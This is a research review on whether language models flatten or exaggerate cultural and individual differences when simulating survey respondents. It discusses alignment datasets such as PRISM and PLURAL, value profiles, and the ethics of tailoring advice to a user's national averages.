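In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on differences within groups. They used 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Qwen, first answered the questions with no information about the user. The models then answered again for each respondent, using a profile of that person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

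The researchers measured agreement by correlating a person's 55 answers with the model's. Without a profile, the average correlation was between 0.34 and 0.60, depending on the model. Profiles raised it for five models and lowered it for the two smallest. The increase was from 0.34 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 0.58 to 0.61 for GPT-5.1. These correlations probably overstate agreement, because some questions have four answer options and others ten, and the published formula doesn't adjust for this. Giving higher numbers on longer scales is therefore enough to raise a model's correlation somewhat.

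Zhong and colleagues calculated a homogenization rate to see whether the models' answers reflected individuals or types. For each group, such as people with the same level of education, they defined the center as the median human answer to each of the 55 questions. The rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to the group's center than the person's own answers were.

The rate was 83% for Qwen 2.5 72B, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Llama 3.1 8B. Among real people it is about 50%, because if you pick two members of a group at random, each is equally likely to be closer to the center.

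A high rate could mean that a model gives middling answers to everyone. To check this, Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test, shuffling people among the groups 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. A model passes if its rate for the real groups is higher than for 95% of the shuffled ones, which shows that its answers move toward the center of the person's own group in particular. Five of the models passed for all six attributes. Qwen 2.5 7B passed for only three, despite a rate of 69%, so a rate well above 50% isn't enough to show that a model is using the profile.

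### Is it just a good guess?

Someone who knows only six facts about a stranger should guess something close to the group's average. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the standard proof that guessing the average has the smallest expected squared error. If the variance within a group is 1, that error is 1 for guessing the average and 2 for answering like a randomly chosen member, because on average the member's squared distance from the average is added to the user's. A model that imitated random members could match the human rate of 50%, but it would predict a particular user's answers less accurately than a model that always gave the average.

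The profiles also left out the most useful fact, the person's country. They gave the continent instead, so a model had to make the same guess for Japan and Pakistan. (One published answer mentions Serbia, so some prompts may have included the country.) In World Values Survey data, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that changing the country shifted the distribution of answers more than changing age, education, income or gender.

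Zhong and colleagues argue that the models weren't aiming for accuracy, because Qwen 2.5 7B moved people toward the center even though the profiles made its answers less accurate. But the model could also have been aiming for accuracy and guessed badly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy on individuals means little without a comparison, such as a simple statistical prediction from the same facts.

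Suchecki and Florès (2026) made that comparison in *Answering the persona, not the person*, with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received each person's country, nine facts about their life and their answers to the 21 value portraits, then answered 15 other questions as that person. A regression on the same profiles explained 19% of the variance in the real answers.

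If a model always made the best possible guess from a person's profile, the variance of its answers would be an estimated 19% of the human variance, based on the regression. The profiles instead produced variance equal to 62% of the human variance in Gemini's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. The models left out most of the variation among people with the same profile, as a best guess should, but they greatly exaggerated how strongly people's answers depend on their profiles. The regression may have missed some real patterns, but the excess remained when Suchecki and Florès assumed that the survey answers were only half reliable.

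The models were also less accurate than the regression. Their answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they were imitating, compared with 0.44 for the regression's predictions.

The exaggeration was extreme on whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important things for children to learn. In both models, answers varied more between profiles than real people's answers varied in total. On interest in politics, the models understated the differences. One model chose "quite interested" for 80% of the profiles and the other for 89%, compared with a third of real respondents.

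The models exaggerated mainly because they relied far too heavily on whichever stated value sounded most like the question. If a profile said that someone cared about nature, for example, that largely determined how responsible the model said the person felt for climate change. Country contributed less to the exaggeration. It accounted for 6% of the variance in human answers, 9% in Gemini's and 4% in GPT-5-mini's.

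### What changes in a conversation

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with conversations about careers or investments. The homogenization rate fell for all seven models, from an average of 66% to 44%. They suggest that a short list of attributes prompts a model to produce a group's typical answers, while a conversation supplies details that counteract this.

The effect varied by model. GPT-5.1's rate was still 81% after three exchanges about careers but fell to 24% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate began dropping with the first exchange, while Qwen 2.5 72B's was still 73% after five.

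But the improvement may not be real, because GPT-5 had written the user's side of these conversations from the same profiles. Any personal details beyond the profile were invented, so they couldn't bring the model closer to the real respondent. GPT-5.1's agreement with respondents fell from 0.61 with profiles to 0.54 with career conversations and 0.57 with investment conversations, both slightly below its score with no information. A rate of 24% also means that its answers were usually further from the group's center than the real person's, which is a different error rather than an improvement.

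One check used 80 real conversations from PRISM instead of invented users. Three of the four models tested moved significantly further from the group's center when given a conversation rather than a profile. But the check measured only distance from the center, so it can't show whether the answers came closer to those users' views.

Another experiment's result is harder to explain as good guessing. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a respondent's profile along with short statements drawn from that person's survey answers, such as that the person strongly values family. The statements should have moved the model's answers toward the individual's, but the homogenization rate rose from 81% to 93%. The researchers tested only one model and call the result preliminary.

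### Societies that look too much alike

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found the opposite error when they asked models about whole societies. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as kissing, flirting or reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society. Because the models estimated only averages, this task doesn't test whether they overlook differences between individuals.

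The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey averages did (43% to 49%). The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. For a typical scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in behavior that some consider vulgar.

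The models weren't simply reluctant to use the ends of the scale, since within a society they spread their ratings across the scenarios more widely than the respondents did. And some shrinking is reasonable if a model knows little. For the best possible guesses:

spread of the guesses = correlation with the truth × true spread

GPT-5 made societies look too similar, but its estimates would probably have been more accurate if it had made them look even more similar. Given their average correlation of 0.27 with the real averages, the estimates would have been most accurate if they had varied about 27% as much as the real averages, but they varied 49% as much. This calculation is rough because the correlation and the 49% are both averages over many scenarios, but correcting them for sampling error doesn't change the conclusion. Developers therefore can't fix the problem by increasing the estimated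 differences, because that would also magnify the mistakes about how the societies differ.

About 70% of the respondents were students, and the samples weren't representative. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the averages for students alone were almost the same as for all respondents, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

When Eriksson and colleagues didn't name a society, the models' ratings were generally closest to the ratings the same models gave for the United States, but not especially close to those of real Americans.

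A country's name gives a model some information about how people there answer surveys. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026), Qwen 2.5 7B answered 42 survey questions as people from 30 countries. When the prompt gave only a person's gender and age, the model's average answers for each country were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country raised the correlation to 0.52, and more personal details brought no consistent improvement. But the model's averages varied only 22% to 28% as much as the real ones, and averaging the survey results of a country's neighbors predicted that country's answers more accurately than the model did.

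### One language, fourteen countries

The language of a question can affect a model's answer more than the country it names. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on survey questions about countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries 46.5% of the time when asked in English and 66.5% of the time when asked in Arabic, although surveys show real differences between these countries.

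Identical answers for two countries aren't always wrong, because an accurate model that has to choose a whole number would give a 2 for countries averaging 2.1 and 2.4 on a four-point question. But the countries were the same in both languages, so rounding doesn't explain why Arabic made the answers more alike. In three models, Zahraei and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that responded to Arabic text much more reliably than any pattern did to a particular country.

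Eriksson and colleagues' results at first seem to contradict this, because using each society's own survey language made the models' estimates differ more between societies. Both results make sense if models respond partly to the language itself, so that estimates for different countries diverge when the languages differ and converge when the language is shared. Using local languages made the estimated differences match the real ones better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the real difference between them in either English or Arabic. A developer who translates prompts into Arabic to make a model more culturally accurate may end up with a model that treats users from different Arab countries alike.

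### Too much agreement, or too little

A country's average also doesn't show how strongly its people agree. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, estimates this without needing to know the right answers in advance. It first correlates each pair of people's answers across a set of questions. If people answer from one shared outlook, most pairs will be positively correlated, and a single statistical factor will account for much of the pattern. When every pair in a large group correlates at 0.3, that factor explains about 30% of the variance.

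A person's "competence" score measures how closely their answers match the majority's, so a well-informed dissenter would score low. The group's consensus answers are the average of everyone's answers, weighted by these scores.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied this method to World Values Survey answers in 12 subject areas from ten countries. They treated ten language models, each given six prompts, as 60 extra respondents per country. They compared the strength of the models' consensus with that of the real respondents, and checked how often the two groups' consensus answers matched.

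On religion and corruption, the models' consensus answers matched people's 80% to 100% of the time, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but their answers matched the human consensus on fewer than half of the questions. On happiness, the models agreed with one another much less than respondents did in the five countries with little ethnic diversity, including Japan and Germany.

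The excess agreement is hard to interpret because five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family and all ten ran at a setting that minimizes randomness, so they were bound to agree more than unrelated models would. Too little agreement is more informative, because it appeared despite these similarities.

### How both kinds of difference can shrink

These findings are compatible because what makes groups look distinct is the gap between them relative to the spread within them. That is Cohen's d, and in a model's answers it becomes:

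d in the model = real d × (gap ratio / spread ratio)

The gap ratio compares the model's gaps between groups with the real ones, and the spread ratio does the same for the spread within groups. If both are 0.5, d doesn't change. If the spread shrinks more than the gaps do, the model's groups overlap less than the real ones, even though no gap has grown. The table applies this to two groups with a real d of 0.4.

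| Answers | Spread ratio | Gap ratio | d | Person from the higher group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Zhong and colleagues | 0.49 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Wang | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 55% |

GPT-5.1 made groups more distinct without exaggerating the gaps between them. Qwen 2.5 7B appears to increase the contrasts between groups in one study and reduce them in the other. Zhong and colleagues grouped people by age, education and similar attributes, while Wang grouped them by country. The studies also used different questions and prompts, and Zhong and colleagues' ratios are rough because they calculated gaps from rounded medians. Still, a finding that a model stereotypes is too vague to act on unless it specifies the groups and the questions.

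Neither ratio shows whether a model puts a group on the correct side of a contrast. A model could get both ratios right and still misrepresent Japan. The three advice models may have done this when they gave Japanese users answers that were no more individualist than those they gave Chinese users.

### Is the prompt or the training responsible?

Most of these studies varied the prompts given to an already trained model, so they can't show how it came to answer as it did. Some errors come from the prompt alone. When Wang gave Qwen a numerical scale without labels, on which low numbers meant agreement, it ranked countries almost backwards on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish (a correlation of −0.82). Labeling the two ends of the scale in words largely removed such reversals across the questions tested, without changing the model. Eriksson and colleagues leave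 open whether their models lack knowledge of everyday norms or the prompts failed to bring it out.

To test what training causes, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one end of each of Hofstede's six dimensions, such as individualism or collectivism. The training questions were everyday dilemmas with one answer for each end. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training.

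More training also made the models worse at giving the opposite kind of answer when told to. A model trained toward individualism increasingly gave individualist answers even when asked for a collectivist one. In most of these failures, it could no longer identify which answer was the collectivist one. After a little extra training on telling the two sides apart, Llama's success at taking whichever side was requested rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers stayed largely the same.

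Real preference data is rarely this one-sided, but standard training can turn a modest majority among annotators into an answer the model gives almost every time. In the usual theory of RLHF, training multiplies a model's initial odds of giving answer A over answer B by e^(β × (r_A − r_B)), where r is the reward model's score for an answer and β is higher when developers let the model move further from its starting point. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the difference in reward is about 0.41. A model that starts with even odds will then choose A 60% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 5 and 98% if β is 10, even though no annotator labeled B as wrong.

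Dierking and colleagues' experiment shows that training can cause this kind of narrowing, though they don't claim that it describes the chatbots people use, whose training combines many aims. Models trained on data from the PLURAL project also show compression. The Arabic results suggest that training data can also have the opposite effect. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, gave all 14 countries the same answer only 22.6% of the time, though it differs from the other models in more than its data.

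## How can training data represent a culture without stereotyping it?

Training data can represent a culture without stereotyping it if it records individuals' preferences, including disagreements between people from the same country, and if training and testing don't average those disagreements away. Recent datasets record disagreement far better than CultureLLM, which kept one answer per culture. But most of that disagreement is still lost when developers train one model per country and compare it with a single score for that country.

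### Why the answers on offer must differ

PRISM, an important early dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links detailed profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their choices among answers by 21 language models. But over 40% of the participants came from the United States or Britain and over 65% were white, according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). India and Japan had nine participants each, and Brazil and Malaysia had one each. With nine people per country, about half of the variation between country averages would be due to chance, even if 10% of the variation between individuals lay between countries (an ICC of 0.10).

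*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem, which more participants wouldn't have solved. A choice between two answers reveals a value only if the answers differ in that value. For example, when a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss," a religious annotator might prefer an answer that draws on her faith. If all the answers on offer are secular, she can only choose the best-written one. Her choice then looks the same as an atheist's, and no training method can recover the difference.

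To find out how much models' answers vary, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a request for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose among four short answers to each. Most sets of answers varied along one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, with one answer at each end, one in the middle, and one that Llama 3.3 had given by default.

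The researchers scored people's choices on both axes and compared them with the answers of 21 models from early 2025 or earlier. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and favored self-expression. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, 60% to 80% of the time none of the four was on the traditional side, or none was on the survival side.

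The 41% probably understates how popular the models were, because the main analysis excluded every choice of the default Llama answer. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected if people chose randomly among the four answers. Some people may have liked its style more than its values.

The most important result for alignment data is that the two axes explained little of the difference between countries, although Inglehart and Welzel designed them to separate countries. People within each country differed widely on both axes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the axes explained little between countries because the study asked about everyday tasks, whereas the World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride. The results do not support a developer's assumption that Indians want more traditional travel tips than Italians.

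The spread within countries is harder to interpret. If the two axes had equal numbers of requests, each person saw about seven per axis, and leaving out the default answer reduced that to three or four choices. Someone choosing at random would land in the bottom or top quarter of the scale roughly a third of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between people is therefore probably due to chance, and measuring how much would require many more choices per person.

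### Asking for four different answers at once

The usual way to get several answers from a model is to repeat the same request with some randomness. When GPT-4o was given "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" this way, it produced four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" that differed in wording but not in their attitude to work.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked for all four answers at once and told the model to make them represent diverse values. One of the new answers was that procrastination might be a sign that the user needs a break or some company. The others were an offer to talk through the task, a suggestion to start with just five minutes, and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity. A person's choice among these gives some indication of how she weighs work against rest. The researchers call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind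 of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether a model could learn a preference from such data. GPT-4o played an annotator who always chose the more traditional answer, and they trained Llama 3.1 8B on its choices using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model. With ordinary sampling, the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's in 49% of comparisons, so it had not learned the preference. The figure rose to only 56% with PRISM's answers, even though these came from 21 different models, and to 81% with the new method.

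Like CultureSPA, the method depends on how a model represents "diverse values". The risk of stereotyping is lower because the model only proposes answers and people choose among them. If the model writes an answer meant for traditional people and nobody in Brazil wants it, the data will show that. But the data will still miss any value that the model's answers never express.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset and presented the final version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of them are not in English. Half the annotators made at least 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can directly measure disagreement on a single question. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to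 judge by their own opinions and ignore what others might value.

The annotators still aren't typical of their countries. In India, 69% were men, 74% were under 35, and about 82% had completed a degree or other post-secondary education. Everyone needed some English to read the instructions. Zhang and colleagues provide smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance them by education and warn against treating them as fully representative.

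### From survey answers to half a million preferences

Community Alignment covers only five countries because recruiting and paying annotators is expensive. PLURAL, which Agarwal and colleagues released in July 2026, avoids that cost by converting existing survey answers into preference pairs. The answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries.

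The researchers sorted the survey's 59 groups of questions and kept the 41 that concern how people should behave or what they should aim for. For each of 20 countries, they drew 100 respondents who matched the population in sex, age and education. For every respondent and group of questions, they gave one of three language models the person's demographic details and answers. The model wrote five situations in which that person might ask an AI for advice, each with an answer the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject. A second step expanded the answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 "triplets" of a situation and its two answers, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five situations multiply to 410,000.

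In one published example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against it and recommends reporting the danger through official channels. That answer is a language model's guess at what someone with a survey respondent's answers would want to hear, not something the respondent said. Re3Culture found that people's questionnaire answers barely predicted which value they put first in a concrete situation.

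The conversion also loses the strength of people's opinions. The models were instructed to take sides and not to sound neutral, so a respondent who leaned only slightly one way may still end up with five firm preferences.

The models added details of their own too. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. They count added cultural details, such as *oyakoko*, the Japanese idea of devotion to one's parents, as a strength. But if a Japanese respondent said only that family is important to her, a model that adds *oyakoko* attributes a stereotypical reason to her. Other details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

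### Does the generated data keep people's differences?

PLURAL's main advantage over CultureLLM and CulturePark is that two people from the same country can have opposite preferences. To check that this diversity survived the conversion, Agarwal and colleagues took 100 people from each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and measured how far apart every two compatriots were in the survey and in the generated data. For the generated data, they turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the rejected answers from the preferred ones to cancel whatever the two have in common, such as the setting.

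The two sets of distances had nearly the same distribution, differing on average by about 5% of the typical distance between two people. The generated Japanese respondents therefore hadn't collapsed into one type. The models also didn't keep reusing the same situations, since only 3.3% of question pairs among similar respondents were close in meaning.

However, the test compares only the overall spread. The distribution could have stayed the same even if the models had mixed up the respondents, so that people who agreed in the survey disagreed in the generated data. A stronger test would check whether the same pairs of people were far apart in both the survey and the generated data.

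A second test looked at differences between countries, using a simple classifier to identify which of the five countries a person came from. Its accuracy was 89.4% on the survey answers and 78.0% on the generated data, compared with 20% for random guessing, so much of what distinguishes the countries survived in the generated data. Some of the 78.0% may come from added local detail, though, because subtracting the answers removes a detail like *oyakoko* only if it appears in both.

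In the last comparison, Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries, gave each version 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE's nine dimensions, and had GPT-5 Mini score the answers from 1 to 7. Training reduced the average distance from the country's GLOBE scores by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced the distance by at most 6.3%. In a separate test for India with 5,000 examples each, training on PLURAL data reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for data based on invented Indian personas, so the real survey answers evidently helped.

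The researchers also asked people in three countries whether the trained or original model's answer was more typical of values commonly held there. The trained model won 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result wasn't statistically significant. But the question measured a perceived norm, so an answer that repeats a popular stereotype would do well. One Japanese evaluator wrote that her country's values emphasize harmony but that she personally cares more about "individual expression and human diversity." The evaluators also said which answer fitted their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't report those results because they considered the sample too small to estimate what a whole population values.

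| Dataset | Size | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people, 75 countries | Each person's own choices | Most non-Western countries, and values missing from the answers on offer |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people, 5 countries | Many choices per person, and disagreement on the same prompt | Most countries, and less educated people |
| PLURAL | 2,000 people, 20 countries | Variety within countries, from representative surveys | Strength of opinion, and people's actual choices between answers |

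### How averaging returns

PLURAL contains individual preferences, but each country's model was trained on the preferences of all 100 people together. Some of these people disagree, and the training data doesn't show whose values each preference pair reflects, apart from a few personal details in some prompts. Training can then turn a modest majority into a nearly constant answer, as in standard RLHF.

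The trained models also understate the differences between countries. The five countries' GLOBE profiles differ by an average of 0.494 points per dimension, but the five models differed by only 0.089 points, about 18% as much. Switching to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred answers and ignores the rejected ones, raised this to 23%, and a second pass through the data raised it to 30%. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5 Mini's scores and managers' survey answers aren't the same kind of measurement. But the data were the same each time, so the training method must account for part of the loss.

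Most of the improvement on GLOBE for India seems to come from a shift that all five models share, and little from anything specific to India. Training on Indian data reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943 points, an improvement of 27.7%. Since the trained models typically differ by only 0.089 points, a model trained on another country's data would probably be within about 1.03 points of India's scores, which would already be an improvement of 21%.

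The test couldn't have rewarded diversity within a country, because each model gave one fixed answer to each dilemma and only its average score counted. A model that could express both sides of a disagreement among Japanese people would have scored no better than one that always took the middle position.

Averaging can also happen before training, when developers reduce several ratings of an answer to one. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers about gender-related subjects. In 85.3% of cases, people who rated the same answer disagreed, though on a five-point scale even a 4 and a 5 count as disagreement. People in the same demographic group also disagreed. Agreement about toxicity within these groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a measure where 1 means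 raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict.

Models trained on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on the majority's verdict. This is a good practical reason to keep minority ratings, but the difference may partly reflect the amount of data, because majority voting reduced 5,475 separate toxicity ratings to at most 1,761.

### Describing people by their values

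Developers can avoid some of this averaging by telling the model whose preference it is learning. Several recent projects do this with a "value profile", which describes what the person cares about rather than their age, gender or country.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a short profile of the values behind some of a person's past ratings. A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much each kind of information reduced the prediction error. For example, if the error is 1.0 with no information about the person, 0.80 with all the past ratings and 0.86 with the profile, the profile keeps 70% of the useful information.

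Profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets tested. They were also more informative than a person's full demographic description on every dataset that included one, except a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

In a dataset of toxicity ratings, sorting people into just two groups by their profiles predicted their ratings better than sorting them by country. The two groups differed mainly in how easily offensive language bothered them. When the researchers used four groups, each cut across the demographic categories almost evenly. But a high tolerance for offensive language is closer to a rating habit than to a value in Schwartz's sense, and it might not predict anything about family duty. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a profile is a guess, since different values can lead to the same ratings, and that people may not want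 a system to infer their values at all.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, asked people about their values instead. They used answers from 959 Americans to a 57-item version of Schwartz's portraits, which measures 19 values. After the usual correction for a person's average rating, values that matter less to her than her average have negative scores. A language model then judged how relevant each value was to the question (0, 0.5 or 1), and the system calculated:

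priority = importance to the person × relevance to the question

Suppose the Japanese user scores 1.0 on hedonism, 0.8 on self-direction, 0.5 on benevolence and −0.3 on conformity. For her question about her career and her parents, the relevance of these values might be 0, 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives priorities of 0, 0.8, 0.25 and −0.3. Without using her nationality, the system would prompt the model to emphasize self-direction and benevolence and to give conformity less weight.

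Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 152 very different profiles and invented dilemmas. They measured how well the ranking of values in an answer matched the user's ranking, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| What the model received | Match with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.133 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 |
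| The most relevant values | 0.372 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training for each value | 0.522 |

The demographic details made practically no difference, while the values helped a great deal. All the users were American, so the study can't show what a country label would have added. The researchers also chose the most dissimilar profiles they could find, which left more room for improvement than there would be with ordinary users.

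The effect on readers was much smaller than the table suggests. In a test without the extra training, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed the chosen values, and the scores rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale after the model received the most relevant values. No one tested whether users preferred the adapted answers. The method assumes that people want advice that fits their questionnaire responses, and Re3Culture gives reason to doubt this. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also point out that advice tailored to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, so the same profile could be used to manipulate that person. They think profiles should be used only if users consent and can withdraw that consent.

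Value profiles can describe groups too. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) built profiles for 22 American groups from 5% of the groups' survey answers. In most cases, these profiles predicted a group's most common answer better than the group's name did. They describe the group more accurately, but they still assign the same answer to everyone in it.

### A checklist for developers

1. Report the ICC and the overlap for each question, not just a classifier's accuracy. Even where Americans chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, only about 7% of the variance was between the two countries.

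2. Keep each respondent's answers together under an anonymous ID. Sorensen and colleagues' method needs such records. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they also let researchers separate how much people differ from one another from how much a single person's answers vary. Nobody can reconstruct this from averages.

3. Sample subgroups and publish their sizes. PLURAL's 100 people per country fall into 24 combinations of sex, age and education, or about four people in each. Even for a whole country, a percentage based on 100 people has a margin of error of up to 10 points. That is enough to detect the gap between Japanese and Americans on obedience but not the one on independence.

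4. Label each answer as a personal value or a perceived norm. PLURAL's training data come from the first kind of question and its human evaluation from the second, so a model could do well on the evaluation by moving away from what people said about themselves.

5. Date the data. PLURAL's survey answers are from 2017 to 2022, while the GLOBE scores used to test its models appeared in 2004. If a country's values changed in between, a model that learned the newer ones correctly would lose points.

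6. Test on individuals as well as averages. The homogenization that Zhong and colleagues measured doesn't show up in average agreement. The reverse check matters too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests adding up a model's predictions for individuals to see whether they reproduce the real spread of opinion, since a system can serve its most frequent users well and still misrepresent the population.

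## When should a model use what it knows about a user's country?

Knowing a user's country can help a model understand her circumstances and guess what she hasn't said, and the argument for guessing is mostly statistical. But the country's average values shouldn't decide what advice she gets, for reasons that are mostly ethical.

### How quickly should a country's average give way?

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to estimate how much a user cares about her parents' wishes, on a scale from 1 to 7. The chatbot has her country's average and whatever she has said so far. Each of her answers is an imperfect sign of her view, because she may be exaggerating or thinking of an unusual case. The standard way to combine the two is a weighted average:

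estimate = w × (average of her answers) + (1 − w) × (country average)

w = k × W / (k × W + E)

Here k is the number of answers, W is the true variance among people in her country, and E is the error variance of one answer. If W and E are equal, the weight on her own answers, w, is k / (k + 1), which is 0.5 after one answer and 0.8 after four. If her country averages 5 and her answers average 2, the estimate starts at 5 and falls to 3.5 after one answer and 2.6 after four.

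A user's answers should count for less when they are noisier. In Re3Culture, people's questionnaire answers barely predicted which value they put first in a concrete situation, so a general remark about family may have a large E. If E is three times W, four answers get a weight of 0.57. But if a user writes that she doesn't want to give up her career, E is close to zero for that question, so that one sentence should almost completely outweigh the national average.

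When W and E are equal, knowing the country reduces the expected squared error of the best guess by ICC / (k + 1), compared with starting from the average of all countries. (The ICC here is for people's real views, without survey error.)

| ICC | User has said nothing | After one answer | After four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 20% | 8% |

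For most values, knowing a user's country helps a little at the start of a conversation and hardly at all later. It helps more on questions that divide countries sharply, such as whether society should accept homosexuality. In every row, asking the user one question halves the benefit of knowing her country.

A model may also be wrong to start from the national average, because people who ask for advice aren't a random sample of their country. Suppose 20% of young adults want to refuse the match their family proposes, and they are four times as likely as the others to ask a chatbot about it. Then half of those who ask will want to refuse.

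### Why a good guess can be bad advice

The weighted average minimizes squared error, which treats a guess that is too high as just as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. But mistakes in advice can do very unequal harm. Suppose advice to put family first would suit 70% of users in a country, and would harm each of the other 30% three times as much as it helps each of the 70%. The total harm (0.3 × 3 = 0.9) is then greater than the total benefit (0.7), even though the advice suits most users. Following the majority would do more good than harm only if the majority made up more than 75% of users.

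A chatbot that always gives the majority's advice is also wrong for the same minority on every subject where they differ, whether they ask about studies, marriage or work. Errors spread randomly across users would be easier for any one person to bear.

### Does acting on a group average wrong a person?

Some philosophers think that judging a person by her group can wrong her even if the generalization is accurate and does no further harm. Applied to a chatbot, the argument has three premises:

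1. We ought to treat people as individuals.
2. Judging someone by her group while neglecting relevant evidence about her as a person fails to do so.
3. A chatbot that bases its advice on a country's average judges its user in this way.

The conclusion is that the chatbot's developers wrong the user.

Beeghly (2018) reports in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that Richard Arneson and Frederick Schauer doubt the first premise. Arneson sees nothing wrong in responding to people on the basis of statistical indicators. Beeghly's own example is a lost child in a grocery store who takes an adult in uniform for an employee and expects help. The child judges a stranger by group membership but does nothing wrong. An objection to every use of group information would wrongly condemn the child, which is why the second premise mentions neglected evidence.

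Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Benjamin Eidelson give different accounts of what that evidence is. For Lippert-Rasmussen, treating someone as an individual means taking account of all relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. This allows a model to use a country's average, and may require it when the average is relevant. The weighting formula fits his account well because it discards no information.

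Eidelson (2020) ties individuality to autonomy in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, an article on race in American constitutional law. He argues that respecting a person means taking seriously the choices by which she has defined herself and remembering that she can still choose differently. He denies that respect requires people to give up statistical evidence. In his view, inferences from race are disrespectful only when they crowd out evidence of how a person has exercised her autonomy. His standard demands more than the formula does. If a user left her parents' religion after years of thought, a system that counts her decision as one noisy answer among several might produce a good estimate and still give the decision too little weight.

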